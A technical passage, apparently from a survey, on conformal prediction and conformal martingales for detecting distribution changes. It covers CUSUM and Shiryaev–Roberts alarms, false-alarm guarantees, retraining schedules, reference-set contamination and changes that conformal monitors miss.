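With more than two labels, the theorem covers the average ratio over the false labels, and the loss for a particular label can be larger. In Vovk's example, the IID predictor checks whether the sum of all the labels is divisible by the number of possible labels. For ten digits in roughly equal proportions, IID data pass about one time in ten, so the predictor can give an e-value of nearly 10 to the label that makes the sum divisible. An exchangeable distribution can produce such a sum every time, so for any conformal e-predictor there are data for which that label is false and has a conformal e-value of at most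 2.01. The IID predictor's advantage is of little use, because whether the sum is divisible is not evidence about which label is true.

An earlier version of the paper, *Set and functional prediction* (Vovk, 2025), also covers predictors whose output depends on the order of the earlier observations. If such a predictor is valid for exchangeable data, one can average its e-values over all orders of those observations. The corresponding ratio then has expectation at most 1, so this step loses nothing on average.

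The result for p-values is weaker because its proof converts them to e-values and back. Suppose an IID predictor gives the false label a p-value of one in a million. Even with the conversion best suited to this value, the theorem guarantees only that the conformal p-value is below about 0.002 with probability 95%. Vovk leaves open whether a direct argument would give a better bound.

### Inductive randomness predictors

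Without smoothing, split conformal prediction, which Vovk calls inductive, cannot give a p-value below 1/(m + 1), where m is the number of held-back observations. *Inductive randomness predictors* (Vovk, 2025) shows how to go below this limit if the data are IID.

The simplest version classifies each observation as normal or strange, using a rule learned from the training data. Suppose none of 19 held-back observations is strange, but the new observation would be strange with the label y. The conformal p-value of y is then 1/20 (5%). If strange observations have probability q, this outcome has probability q(1 − q)¹⁹, which is at most 1.89% for any q. An inductive randomness predictor therefore gives y a p-value of 1.89%. If one of the 19 is strange, its p-value is 4.35%, compared with a conformal p-value of 10%. If two are strange, the p-values are 7.18% and 15%.

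Vovk illustrates this with normally distributed residuals, counting a residual as strange if its absolute value exceeds 1.96 standard deviations. The prediction interval then always has the same length, and only its error level depends on the held-back data. With 19 held-back residuals, the error level is below 5% about three quarters of the time. The 95% conformal interval extends to the largest held-back residual on each side, and it was longer than the fixed-length interval in 20 of 30 simulations.

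Sorting observations into two groups discards information, so Vovk also constructs predictors that keep the original scores. These predictors' p-values are never higher than the conformal ones and are usually lower. With nine held-back observations, the lowest possible p-value falls from 10% to 3.87%. The next two conformal p-values, 20% and 30%, can fall to 13.02% and 22.67%. The relative improvement is large only when the new observation is stranger than almost all the others.

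Vovk's limit on the improvement, a factor of e, applies to e-values and holds on average. P-values have no such general limit. One can assign a p-value as small as about 10⁻⁹ to one particular set of 20 different scores, but with continuous data those exact scores will practically never occur. Vovk doesn't recommend replacing conformal predictors, because the new predictors are harder to compute and rarely achieve the full factor of e.

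They also lose their guarantee if the data are exchangeable but not IID. Suppose an auditor examines a batch of 20 items in random order, and exactly one is strange. The strange item comes last with probability 5%, but when it does, the new predictor reports a p-value of 1.89%.

### Sets of measures and bets

The exchangeability hypothesis contains many distributions, so a conformal guarantee is a statement about an upper probability. In this sense, conformal validity belongs to imprecise probability. An upper exchangeability probability of at most 5% for an error means that the error probability is at most 5% under every exchangeable distribution.

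The proofs, however, need only ordinary measure theory, not special rules for calculating with upper probabilities. They take an arbitrary exchangeable distribution and show that the new observation's rank is uniform, or that Sceptic's capital is a martingale. Conformal p-values have the same distribution under every exchangeable distribution, so a bettor who sees only these p-values faces a single probability measure, without imprecision. The imprecision returns when we ask which data could have produced them, as with the set {001, 011}.

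A description of conformal testing must specify what the bettor knows as well as which distributions are possible. The usual way to test a hypothesis with many distributions is to test each one separately and reject the hypothesis if every test rejects. According to a summary on Vovk and colleagues' project page, Vovk argues in a 2023 paper that this approach fully covers conformal testing only if the tester may forget some of the data. Measure theory can also express what the bettor knows, by means of a filtration.

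Game-theoretic probability contributes more to the study of efficiency. Vovk defined upper conformal probability as a minimum starting capital, which let him ask how much evidence conformal bets miss. His proof of the N-fold bound constructs the bets explicitly. Neither the coverage of conformal prediction sets nor the universality theorems depend on this definition, and the theorems use e-values but no betting game.

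## Repeated alarms and change detection

A monitor that sounds an alarm when Sceptic's capital first reaches 100 works well in a short run. In a long run, most of the bets take place before anything changes, and they use up the capital that Sceptic needs to detect a late change.

Suppose the betting function equals 1.2 for p-values up to 1/2 and 0.8 above that. While the data are exchangeable, about half of the p-values fall on each side, and one win and one loss together multiply the capital by 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96. After 1,000 steps the capital is typically about 10⁻⁹. If 60% of the p-values then fall below 1/2, the capital grows by about 2% per step. It needs about 1,010 steps to return to its starting value of 1 and another 230 to reach 100. If the change comes after 10,000 steps, the capital takes about 10,400 steps to reach 100. A bettor who started at the change would need about 230 steps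 in either case.

The bets are fair, so the expected capital stays at 1, but this average depends on extremely rare sequences. In *Retrain or not retrain*, Vovk and colleagues fed the Simple Jumper a million uniform p-values in each of 100,000 simulations. Its median final capital was 10⁻¹⁷²⁰, a tenfold loss about every 580 steps. At that rate, the capital becomes too small to store as a standard floating-point number in fewer than 200,000 steps.

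### Two rules that restart the bets

Statisticians solved this problem long ago for changes between two known distributions. Ewan Page proposed the CUSUM rule in 1954, and the Shiryaev–Roberts rule followed in the 1960s. Volkhonskiy, Burnaev and colleagues (2017), in *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection*, introduced the conformal version of CUSUM. Both rules work with any test martingale whose capital never reaches 0, such as the Simple Jumper. They start with γ₀ = 0 and ψ₀ = 0 and use a threshold c above 1:

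1. At step n, compute the p-value and the factor bₙ by which Sceptic's bet multiplies the capital.
2. For CUSUM, set γₙ = bₙ × max(γₙ₋₁, 1). For Shiryaev–Roberts, set ψₙ = bₙ × (ψₙ₋₁ + 1).
3. Sound an alarm if the statistic is at least c. Then set it back to 0 and continue with the next observation.

The CUSUM statistic is the current capital divided by the lowest earlier capital since the last alarm. It equals what a bettor would now have after starting with 1 at the best possible moment. The Shiryaev–Roberts statistic is the value of a portfolio whose owner invests a further 1 in Sceptic's strategy before every step and never withdraws. The table shows both statistics over two losses and two wins with the betting function above.

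| Step | Factor | Capital | CUSUM | Shiryaev–Roberts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1.44 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.77 | 1.20 | 2.93 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 0.92 | 1.44 | 4.71 |

After step 4 the original bettor is still losing, while CUSUM already shows the full gain from the two wins.

### How often false alarms occur

For IID data, the expected wait for a Shiryaev–Roberts alarm with threshold c is at least c. Vovk proves this by tracking the portfolio's value. Its owner has invested n by step n, and all the bets are fair, so its expected value is n. Likewise, at the alarm, its expected value equals the expected number of steps so far. The portfolio is then worth at least c, so the expected wait is at least c. CUSUM with the same threshold has the same guarantee, because it uses only the largest term of the Shiryaev–Roberts sum and so its first alarm never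 comes earlier.

Vovk also proves that, with probability 1, the long-run frequency of false alarms is at most 1/c under either rule. This does not follow from the expected waits alone. For example, the wait for the kth alarm could be (c − 1)k² + 1 steps with probability 1/k² and one step otherwise. Every expected wait is then c, but only finitely many of the long waits happen, and after the last of them there is an alarm at every step. To exclude such cases, Vovk forces an extra alarm whenever L steps have passed without one. This bounds the waits, so a law of large numbers applies. The forced alarms lower the guaranteed average wait by at most c²/L, which tends to 0 as L grows.

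Ville's inequality gives much stronger protection. If the alarm sounds only when Sceptic's capital reaches 100, the probability of ever sounding a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitor runs. With a Shiryaev–Roberts threshold of 100, false alarms may come once every 100 steps, and one usually comes eventually. Stopping the portfolio argument at step n bounds the probability of a false alarm within n steps by n/c. A threshold of 100 million therefore keeps this probability to at most 1% over a million steps.

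The actual wait for a false alarm varies widely. When Vovk and colleagues ran the Shiryaev–Roberts rule on the Simple Jumper with the threshold c set to a million, the mean wait was 1.125 million steps. It exceeded a million because the statistic usually jumps past the threshold. The median was 781,000 steps, and a quarter of the alarms came within 320,000.

The guarantee is very conservative for CUSUM. With a threshold of 400,000, only 820 of 100,000 simulated runs had a false alarm within a million steps. If false alarms come at a steady rate, the average wait for one is about 120 million steps, 300 times the guaranteed minimum.

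Shiryaev–Roberts can also sound an alarm without any evidence. If Sceptic never bets, every factor is 1 and the portfolio grows by 1 at each step, so it sounds an alarm every c steps. CUSUM stays at 1 in this case and never sounds an alarm. For this reason, Vovk and colleagues prefer CUSUM in *Conformal e-testing*.

### CUSUM with conformal e-values

The conformal CUSUM e-procedure uses conformal e-values as the factors bₙ. It sounds an alarm at step n if the product of the e-values from some step after the last alarm through step n reaches c. The running product of conformal e-values is not a test martingale and can violate Ville's inequality badly, but Vovk and colleagues prove that, for exchangeable data, the long-run frequency of false alarms is at most 1/c.

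The proof runs backwards through the record from its last step, N. In this backward game, each e-value is the payoff of a fair or unfavourable bet given everything that came later. The capital of a bettor who works back from step N to step 1 is therefore a test martingale or supermartingale. Under the Shiryaev–Roberts rule, the number of backward alarms is, in the long run, at most about N/c.

Suppose the forward procedure sounds successive alarms at steps a and b. The alarm at b means that the e-values from some step i to step b, with i later than a, have a product of at least c. The backward bettor invests 1 just before step b. By step i, this money has grown by the same factor, because the order of multiplication doesn't matter. The backward rule must therefore sound an alarm somewhere from b to i. Every forward alarm has a backward alarm of its own, so forward alarms cannot be more frequent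 than backward ones.

The guarantee for e-values is weaker than the one for conformal test martingales because it covers only the long-run frequency of false alarms and gives no minimum expected wait for the first alarm. It applies when an operator investigates each alarm, finds it false and continues monitoring the same stream. After a genuine alarm, the operator has to start again.

An earlier procedure in Vovk's 2020 paper on change detection multiplied all the e-values since the last alarm, without maximizing over starting points. Its false-alarm frequency has the same limit, but its product must recover from all losses since the last alarm before it can trigger another.

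### A small change in a coin

Vovk and colleagues tested the e-procedure on 1,000 tosses of a fair coin followed by 1,000 tosses of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The standard CUSUM rule is given both biases and multiplies the capital by the likelihood ratio, which is 1.2 for heads and 0.8 for tails. The e-procedure divides each of these factors by the average factor in the bag, as usual.

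The average factor is close to 1 before the change and remains so shortly afterwards, while there are few new tosses, so the e-values are close to the likelihood ratios. The e-procedure uses the two biases only to choose its score, and its guarantee holds even if both are wrong.

In the simulation, the two CUSUM statistics rose at similar rates for about 300 tosses after the change. The e-procedure's statistic then fell behind as the new tosses became part of the comparison group. For thresholds up to about 1,000, the e-procedure raised an alarm not much later than the standard rule.

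The Simple Jumper did much worse at all three settings tried, in which it redistributed 10%, 1% or 0.1% of its money at each step, because its bets are not designed for this change. Just after the change, 60% of the p-values fall below 1/2, but their mean is still 0.45. The account that bets on small p-values therefore grows by only about 0.7% per toss, compared with 2% for the likelihood ratio.

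The second experiment drew from a Cauchy distribution, which is bell-shaped but has tails so heavy that it has no mean. After 1,000 draws, the distribution's scale fell from 1 to 0.7. The Simple Jumper performed much better than it had with the coin, but its capital still grew slowly at first, and the e-procedure remained clearly ahead. Each experiment shows a single simulation, though Vovk and colleagues report similar results with other random seeds.

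### Bets matched to the expected change

These comparisons gave the e-values an advantage, because their scores were designed for the expected change and the Simple Jumper's bets were not. *Validity and efficiency of the conformal CUSUM procedure* (2025) removes this advantage by also designing the betting function for the expected change.

The nonconformity score is again the likelihood ratio. After a long stretch without a change, an observation's p-value is roughly the probability that an ordinary observation has a likelihood ratio at least as high. The matched betting function reverses this relation, turning the p-value back into a likelihood ratio. For the coin, it equals 1.2 for p-values up to 1/2 and 0.8 above that. If the mean of a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 rises from 0 to μ > 0, the function is

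f(p) = exp(μz − μ²/2),

where z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability p. For μ = 0.2, a p-value of 0.05 multiplies the capital by 1.36 and a p-value of 0.95 multiplies it by 0.71.

Under any IID distribution, the resulting capital has exactly the same distribution as the likelihood-ratio capital has under the assumed pre-change distribution. A threshold tuned for the standard CUSUM rule therefore gives the same pattern of false alarms in the conformal version, even if the assumed pre-change distribution is wrong.

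The study simulated 1,000 observations before a change and 1,000 after it. It used the same coin, a rise in a normal mean from 0 to 0.2, and changes in a normal variance from 1 to 1.1 or 0.9. When the bets were matched, the p-value and e-value statistics were very close for the coin and the mean, and fairly close for the variance. The e-procedure's advantage over the Simple Jumper therefore came largely from the choice of bets.

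The two methods differed more clearly in 10,000 simulations in which no change occurred. For the coin and the mean, the final products of e-values had nearly the same distribution as the likelihood-ratio capital, but for the variance the distributions differed visibly. The difference was largest, though, for bets on a coin's bias moving from 0.1 to 0.9, with only 100 observations. A threshold tuned for the likelihood ratio may therefore give the wrong false-alarm rate for e-values.

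Theorems limit how far both methods fall behind the likelihood ratio after a change. In the coin experiment, the theorem for e-values guarantees with 95% probability that their product stays within a factor of about 3 of the likelihood ratio over the first 30 tosses after the change. For matched bets on p-values, the factor is about 200. Since the likelihood ratio typically grows only 1.8-fold in 30 tosses, neither theorem explains how well the methods do in the simulations.

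### When to retrain

*Retrain or not retrain* (2021) applied the alarm rules to a deployed predictor of wine quality. In each of 1,000 simulations, Vovk and colleagues trained a model on 1,000 white wines and started the Simple Jumper on another 1,000 white wines. They then switched to 1,000 red wines and counted how many of these it processed before raising an alarm. The table gives the median delays.

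| Nonconformity score | Capital reaches 100 | CUSUM reaches 10⁴ | Shiryaev–Roberts reaches 10⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| residual, neural network | 55 | 55 | 51 |
| residual, random forest | 70 | 68 | 64 |
| residual, support vector regression | 156 | 156 | 142 |
| absolute residual, support vector regression | 720 | 721 | 562 |
| distance to the nearest training wine | 29 | 29 | 27 |

The choice of score affects how soon the alarm sounds far more than the choice of alarm rule does. Among the residuals, the neural network's gave the earliest alarm, and its accuracy also fell the most after the switch to red wines. The distance to the nearest training wine gave an even earlier alarm, but it doesn't use the quality ratings. It can therefore raise an alarm when the wines have changed but the predictions are still good and there is no need to retrain.

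The three rules perform almost equally because the change occurs early. After 1,000 steps without a change, the Simple Jumper's capital is typically about 1/50. To reach 100, it must then grow about 5,000-fold, similar to the growth CUSUM requires. After 10,000 steps, it would have to grow by a factor of more than 10¹⁹, while the CUSUM threshold would still be 10⁴.

Vovk and colleagues turned these rules into two retraining schedules. Both divide the training data into three folds, hold back each fold in turn, and run a separate martingale on each held-back fold and then on the new data. An operator retrains early if two of the three martingales reach 100. The schedules differ in what happens later:

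- In the variable schedule, the operator chooses a target lifespan C, such as a million observations, and retrains when two of the three Shiryaev–Roberts statistics reach C. Without a change, the expected lifespan is around C, but the actual one is hard to predict.
- In the fixed schedule, the operator retrains on a planned date, or earlier if two of the three CUSUM statistics reach a higher threshold. For a lifespan of a million observations, this threshold is 400,000.

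The fixed schedule leads to unnecessary early retraining with probability at most 3%. Each of the three martingales falsely reaches 100 with probability at most 1%, so the expected number that do is at most 0.03, and the probability that two or more do is at most 1.5%. The same calculation applies to the CUSUM statistics, using the false-alarm rate from the simulations.

Both schedules have a weak period in the middle, when the capital is already low but a threshold of 400,000 is still unnecessarily high. Vovk and colleagues therefore add a CUSUM threshold that grows as 4n at step n. With the Simple Jumper, the original threshold of 100 on the capital is the easiest to reach for changes in roughly the first 900 steps. The growing threshold is the easiest for changes from then until step 100,000, and the fixed CUSUM threshold of 400,000 is the easiest for later changes. The growing threshold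 could also replace the other two, since it raised a false alarm within a million steps in only 793 of 100,000 simulated runs.

*Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) describes a package that offers the same choice of rules, with alarm thresholds for the capital, CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts. It also has a "restart-mixture" process, which reacts better to late changes and keeps Ville's bound on the probability of ever sounding a false alarm. One way to build such a process is to divide the starting capital in advance among bettors who start at different steps, giving the nth bettor a share of 1/(n(n + 1)), so that the shares add up to 1. The bettor who starts at step 10,000 has about 10⁻⁸ and must multiply it by 10¹⁰ to reach 100. That factor is large, but far smaller than the 10¹⁹ needed by a Simple Jumper that has been betting from the start.

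The package leaves the response to an alarm to the user. To choose the data for retraining, Vovk and colleagues suggest running a martingale backwards from the most recent observations until it detects a change. Retraining may be unnecessary, however. *Conformal Repair on a Budget* (*Proceedings of the Fifteenth Symposium on Conformal and Probabilistic Prediction with Applications*, Proceedings of Machine Learning Research, 2026) compares several repairs of a linear model whose prediction intervals have lost coverage. The operator tries the repairs in order of the resources they require and stops at the first that restores coverage without making the intervals too wide. In simulations, recalibrating the intervals or correcting a constant bias was often enough. A full refit was most clearly necessary when the slope of the relationship had changed a great deal. When the noise had increased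 sharply, the usual obstacle was the limit on interval width, which refitting could not overcome.

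## Changes that conformal monitors miss or find late

The retraining schedules above work only if an alarm follows soon after a change. Ville's inequality limits false alarms but does not guarantee that a real change will ever trigger one. A conformal monitor can miss a change because the new observations gradually come to look normal, or because its score or its bet does not respond to that change. It can also raise alarms constantly because its scores were never exchangeable.

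### New observations in the reference set

In the online protocol, observations from after a change soon join the reference set for later ones. If the change comes after 1,000 observations, then 300 observations later, 23% of the reference set comes from after the change. Shaer, Bar and colleagues (2026), in *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales*, call this test-time contamination.

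Suppose that after 1,000 observations, a change makes every new score higher than every old one. The first new observation gets a p-value below 0.001. Later ones also rank above all the old scores, but on average above only half of the earlier new ones. The average p-value therefore rises to about 0.12 after 300 new observations, 0.25 after 1,000 and 0.45 after 9,000, compared with 0.5 if nothing had changed.

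The effect of a small change on the p-values can fade before the bettor has gained enough to raise an alarm. Suppose that after 1,000 observations the distribution changes so that a new score exceeds an old one with probability 55%. The average p-value drops at first to 0.45, which is 0.05 below its value without a change. After m new observations, this gap is 0.05 × 1,000/(1,000 + m). For small gaps, the best linear bet adds about six times the squared gap to the logarithm of the capital at each step. The capital then typically takes about 440 steps to grow 100-fold, compared with about 310 if the gap stayed at 0.05. If the change came after only 200 observations, the capital would typically grow about 20-fold over an endless stream, and might never reach an alarm threshold of 100.

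Contamination matters much less for late changes. If the change comes after 100,000 observations, the next 300 make up only 0.3% of the reference set, and detection is delayed mainly by the capital lost before the change. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026) therefore keeps the growing reference set and restarts only the bets. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that the delay then grows logarithmically with the time of the change, and that no monitor with the same control of false alarms can do better.

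### A fixed reference set with a penalty

Shaer and colleagues instead rank every new observation against the same n reference scores. Without a correction, this produces false alarms. The p-values are not independent because they share a reference set, and a bettor can profit indefinitely from that set's chance errors.

Their conditional conformal martingale charges the bettor for this possible error. Let p̂ be the share of reference scores at or below the new score. Each bet multiplies the capital by

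1 + C(η(p̂ − 0.5) − |η|ε),

where η, between −1 and 1, sets the direction and size of the bet, and C is a scaling constant that prevents debt. The penalty ε equals √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)). With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of reference scores below any value is within ε of the true probability. For n = 1,000 and δ = 0.1, ε is about 0.039. If the reference set is this accurate, the average of p̂ without a change lies between 0.461 and 0.539, so no bet is favourable.

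The guarantee limits the probability of ever sounding a false alarm to α, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of reference set. It sets no limit on false alarms for the remaining reference sets. For α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, it therefore bounds the overall probability of a false alarm only by 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 14.5%.

Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, found that the actual false alarm rate stayed below 5% for normally distributed scores. But when they ran the method on fair coin tosses with no change, it raised a false alarm in all 5,000 runs. The method needs scores without ties, because ties raise the average p̂. With coin tosses, a 0 gives p̂ of about 0.5 and a 1 gives p̂ = 1, so the average is about 0.75 instead of 0.5.

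Shaer and colleagues prove that an alarm will eventually sound if a change moves the average of p̂ away from 0.5 by more than ε. They tested the method on ImageNet-C, a collection of photographs with added noise, blur and other corruptions, using a classifier's uncertainty as the score. With at least 500 reference images, the method detected the corruptions sooner than the standard martingale.

The fixed reference set probably doesn't explain this advantage. In the example with a gap of 0.05, the penalty leaves a gap of only 0.011, and the capital would need about 6,000 steps to grow 100-fold, far more than the 440 steps with contamination. Large changes are detected before contamination has much effect. Kuang and Xia found that when the mean of a normal score jumped by two standard deviations, the conditional martingale needed 13 observations to detect 80% of changes and the standard one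 needed 19. By then, new observations made up less than 2% of the reference set. The size of the bets is a more likely explanation. In the versions that Kuang and Xia describe, the standard martingale can gain at most 25% per observation, while the conditional one can gain about 43%.

### Restarts without tuning

The conditional martingale also loses capital while nothing changes. Shaer and colleagues reduce the loss by skipping small bets, but the user must choose the cut-off. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, remove the cut-off and the other tuning parameters by treating each bet as an investment in three assets. One asset is cash, and the other two pay what the largest upward and downward bets would pay. For example, a bet of η = 0.3 keeps 70% of the capital in cash and puts 30% into the upward asset.

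Their method spreads money over all fixed ways of dividing capital among the three assets and lets each investment grow separately. Like the restart mixture described earlier, it starts afresh at every step with a share of the original capital. The share for step s is

ln 2 × (1/ln(s + 1) − 1/ln(s + 2)).

The portfolio that starts at step 4,001 gets about 1/400,000 of the capital. With the earlier shares of 1/(s(s + 1)), it would get only 1/16,000,000. The guarantee against false alarms is the same as for the conditional martingale.

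The delay grows only logarithmically with the time of the change, as it does with the restarts of Bhattacharyya and Ramdas. In simulations where the mean rose by one standard deviation, the conditional martingale's median delay was 24 steps for an immediate change and 216 for a change after 4,000 steps. For the later change, the martingale took 245 steps to detect 90% of changes, while the method of Liu and colleagues took 72. On ImageNet-C with 1,000 reference images, the median delays after 8,000 clean images were 245 for the martingale and 51 for the method of Liu and colleagues. The computing time grows slightly faster than the square of the number of steps, which could become a burden if a monitor runs for years.

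### The exact distribution of the next rank

Kuang and Xia avoid the penalty by calculating how reuse of the reference set affects the odds. Suppose that 19 reference scores divide the number line into 20 slots. Without a change, the first new score is equally likely to fall into any slot. If the first two new scores both fall into the top slot, the third does so with probability 3/22, or about 14%, because the first two suggest that the slot is wide. In general, the score at step t falls into a slot that already holds k new scores with probability

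(1 + k)/(n + t).

This formula is exact for IID data from any distribution if the monitor breaks ties at random. The bettor divides the capital among the slots and receives the amount bet on the correct slot divided by that slot's probability. The resulting predictive rank martingale raises a false alarm with probability at most α, averaged over the reference set and the new data.

The method does not remove the dilution. A run of high scores raises the calculated probability of further high scores, which makes betting on them less profitable. For bets on the average rank, the expected payoff after a change is multiplied by about (n + 1)/(n + t). With n = 1,000 reference scores, it falls to 77% after t = 300 steps, the same reduction that a growing reference set causes.

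The gain comes from dropping the penalty, which matters most when the reference set is small. Kuang and Xia tested this on CIFAR-10-C, another collection of corrupted images. The table gives the number of images needed to detect 80% of the strongest corruptions.

| Clean reference images | Predictive rank martingale | Standard martingale | Conditional martingale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28 | 176 | more than 5,000 |
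| 30 | 23 | 61 | 3,757 |
| 50 | 20 | 40 | 94 |

Here too the standard martingale bet more cautiously than the other two.

After a long period without change, restarts seem to matter more than how a method uses its reference set. With 1,000 reference scores and 4,000 steps without change, the predictive rank martingale took 113 steps to detect 80% of jumps of two standard deviations. The restarting portfolios took 72 steps to detect 90% of jumps of one standard deviation. The next table compares the methods' guarantees.

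| Method | Data required | Probability of ever sounding a false alarm | Delay after t₀ quiet steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard martingale | exchangeable | at most α | can grow in proportion to t₀ |
| Conditional martingale | IID, no ties | at most α, except for a share δ of reference sets | grows in proportion to t₀ for a constant bet |
| Restarting portfolios | IID, no ties | same as the conditional martingale | grows like ln t₀ |
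| Predictive rank martingale | IID | at most α | grows at most roughly like √t₀ |

The last bound requires a large enough reference set. With a small one, no method can be certain to detect a change. An endless stream determines the new distribution exactly, but only the n reference scores carry information about the old one. The monitor has to test whether those n scores could also have come from the new distribution. Suppose the mean of a normal score rises by half a standard deviation and there are 20 reference scores. Kuang and Xia's bound then implies that any method with a false-alarm probability of at most 5% for every distribution detects the change with probability at most 72%, however long it runs. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove a similar result for growing reference sets, where the observations before the change serve as the reference scores.

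### Bets that miss a change

The conditional martingale and the restarting portfolios bet only on whether new scores tend to rank high or low. Like the Simple Jumper, they therefore respond poorly to changes that leave the average rank at one half. When Kuang and Xia raised the standard deviation of a normal score from 1 to 1.5, bets on the average rank almost never led to an alarm within 1,000 steps, while a bet on the distance from the middle rank nearly always did. Dividing the capital equally between the two bets covers both kinds of change and leaves at least half the capital that the better bet would have earned alone.

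One can learn the shape of the change instead of choosing such bets in advance, as Hallberg Szabadváry does with polynomial bets. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas draw a histogram of recent p-values and reorder the ranks so that the most common ranges come last. They then need to bet only that later ranks are more likely than earlier ones. The reordering uses only earlier p-values, so the new p-values are still independent and uniform for exchangeable data.

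### Changes that leave every p-value uniform

No bet can help detect a change if the p-values stay independent and uniform after it. *Conformal Blindness* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) constructs a drastic change with this property. The object x and the label y are both normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 1/2. Given x, the label has mean x/2 and variance 3/4. The score, which is ideal for prediction, measures how improbable the label is given the object, so it depends only on the size of the residual y − x/2.

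Now suppose the mean of x jumps to 20 and the mean of y to 10. The observation (1, 1.2) before the jump and its counterpart (21, 11.2) after it have the same residual, since 1.2 − 0.5 = 11.2 − 10.5 = 0.7. The distribution of the scores has not changed, so the p-values remain independent and uniform. In a simulation with 10,000 observations before the jump and 10,000 after it, the two sets of points did not overlap, yet the Simple Jumper's capital kept falling. A much smaller jump, to a mean of 2 for both x and y, took the capital above 10²⁵⁵ because it raised the average residual from 0 to 1.

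The hidden jump does not harm the predictions. The 95% interval, x/2 plus or minus about 1.7, still contains the label 95% of the time and is no wider than before. Hallberg Szabadváry concludes that conformal martingales test only for changes that make the p-values non-uniform and thereby disrupt the guarantees of conformal prediction.

However, these guarantees concern average coverage, so a hidden change can still harm some people. Suppose that two groups of equal size have normal prediction errors with standard deviations of 1 and 2. If the score is the absolute error, the 95% interval extends about 3.3 on each side of the prediction and covers 99.9% of the first group and 90% of the second. If the two groups exchange error distributions, coverage in the first group drops to 90%, but every p-value remains uniform.

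A second score, such as the Mahalanobis distance, can detect changes that the first one misses. This distance measures how far a point lies from the centre of the earlier data, allowing for their spread and correlation. The point (20, 10) has a distance of 20, while a typical point before the jump has a distance between 1 and 2. A monitor can combine the two scores into one or run a separate martingale for each. With two martingales, each needs a threshold of 200 instead of 100 to keep the total probability of a false alarm at 1%. If the capital grows by 5% per step, this adds about 14 steps to the delay.

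Two scores used together can still miss a change. For example, a faulty sensor might reverse the signs of both x and y whenever x is negative. After the fault, x is never negative, but the size of the residual and the Mahalanobis distance stay the same.

Bhattacharyya and Ramdas show how to measure how much information about a change a score loses. With unlimited earlier data, the best growth rate for bets on the p-values is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the score's distributions after and before the change. This rate never exceeds the same divergence for the observations. For the jump to (20, 10), the divergence is 200 for the observations and 0 for the residual score. A score loses nothing only if it determines the likelihood ratio of the new distribution to the old one, so the ideal score depends on the change.

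It is not known which scores allow completely hidden changes. Hallberg Szabadváry suspects such changes may be rare for flexible models, and that scores recomputed on all the data may be less vulnerable than fixed ones. An attacker who knows the score and the original distribution could search for such a change.

### Models that adapt while they are monitored

*The Premise Is the Problem* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies monitors that raise alarms too often. In the system it describes, a fixed model forecasts the next 96 values of a time series, and a second algorithm, the adapter, learns from recent errors to correct the forecasts. A conformal martingale bets on the adapter's errors, and when it raises an alarm, the adapter resets part of what it has learned.

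The guarantee fails because the scores are not exchangeable. Each score sums the squared errors of 96 values, and consecutive forecasts share 95 of them. For example, if each forecast covered only two values and the errors a, b, c and d were independent, the first three scores would be a² + b², b² + c² and c² + d². Neighbouring scores share a term and have a correlation of 1/2, while the first and third are independent. Reordering the scores would change this pattern, so they are not exchangeable even if the forecasting model is perfect. With 96 values, neighbouring scores have a correlation of 95/96, so high scores come in long runs and the bettor profits from them.

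Han and colleagues simulated 60 streams of 20,000 steps with no change and set the alarm threshold at 20. If the scores are exchangeable, an average of at most three streams should produce an alarm. The table shows how many did. The ranges come from repeating the test with different random numbers to break ties.

| Scoring rule | New values for each forecast | Overlapping values |
|---|---|---|
| fixed at the true model | 2–3 of 60 | 58–59 of 60 |
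| learned by the adapter | 1–2 of 60 | 54–55 of 60 |

Betting only on every 96th score removes the overlap, which restores the guarantee for the fixed scoring rule. It also made alarms less common for the learning adapter, but no theorem applies in that case.

Learning can also cause false alarms when there is no overlap. In another simulation, the adapter's estimate of the noise was still improving when betting began, which made the scores rise slowly. All eleven versions that kept learning the noise level gave alarms in all 60 streams, while the eight that held it fixed each gave alarms in one to three streams. A longer learning period before the first bet removed these alarms.

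On real data, Han and colleagues used three forecasting models and five public series, including weather, traffic and electricity use. The standard martingale raised an alarm in all 180 runs, compared with at most nine expected under exchangeability. The alarms are correct in that the scores are not exchangeable, but they are not evidence that the forecasts had become worse. The errors of the uncorrected models also led to alarms in all 45 runs, so the adapter is not the only cause.

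Adaptation can also hide a real change. When Han and colleagues added a lasting change to the data, the adapter corrected for it within 96 steps and its errors returned to normal. A change detector that monitored the adapter's errors raised no alarm within 960 steps in any of 45 runs. When the same detector monitored the uncorrected model's errors, it raised an alarm in 28 of the 45 runs and in none of the matching runs without the change.

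Responding to an alarm can do further damage. After a three-step disturbance in the weather data, resetting the adapter's uncertainty made its errors grow out of control with two of the three models. In this test the adapter received the true values immediately, which is impossible in practice. With realistic delays, such failures were much rarer, but the adapter's forecasts were worse than the uncorrected ones in 29 of 30 comparisons.

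Han and colleagues recommend checking the monitor's assumptions in the complete system, comparing the adapter with the uncorrected model under realistic delays, and limiting the effect of every automatic response. They studied only one main adapter and forecasts of one length, but any score that sums errors over overlapping forecasts can have the same problem.

The guarantee on false alarms assumes that the scores are exchangeable, so an operator has to check this assumption on the scores in their original order. Shuffling them first would make them exchangeable and hide any violation. No theorem guarantees that a monitor will detect every change, because detection depends on the score, the bet and the kind of change. An operator concerned about a particular change can insert it into past data and count the steps until the alarm.

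## Monitoring a deployed system by coverage or by bets

Prediction sets with 90% coverage miss about one label in ten while the data stay exchangeable. If exchangeability fails, the coverage guarantee no longer limits the miss rate, which may become one in twenty or six in ten. To notice the difference, an operator has to compare the misses with the expected one in ten as the labels come in, and betting is one way to do this.

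### Single alarms and accumulated capital

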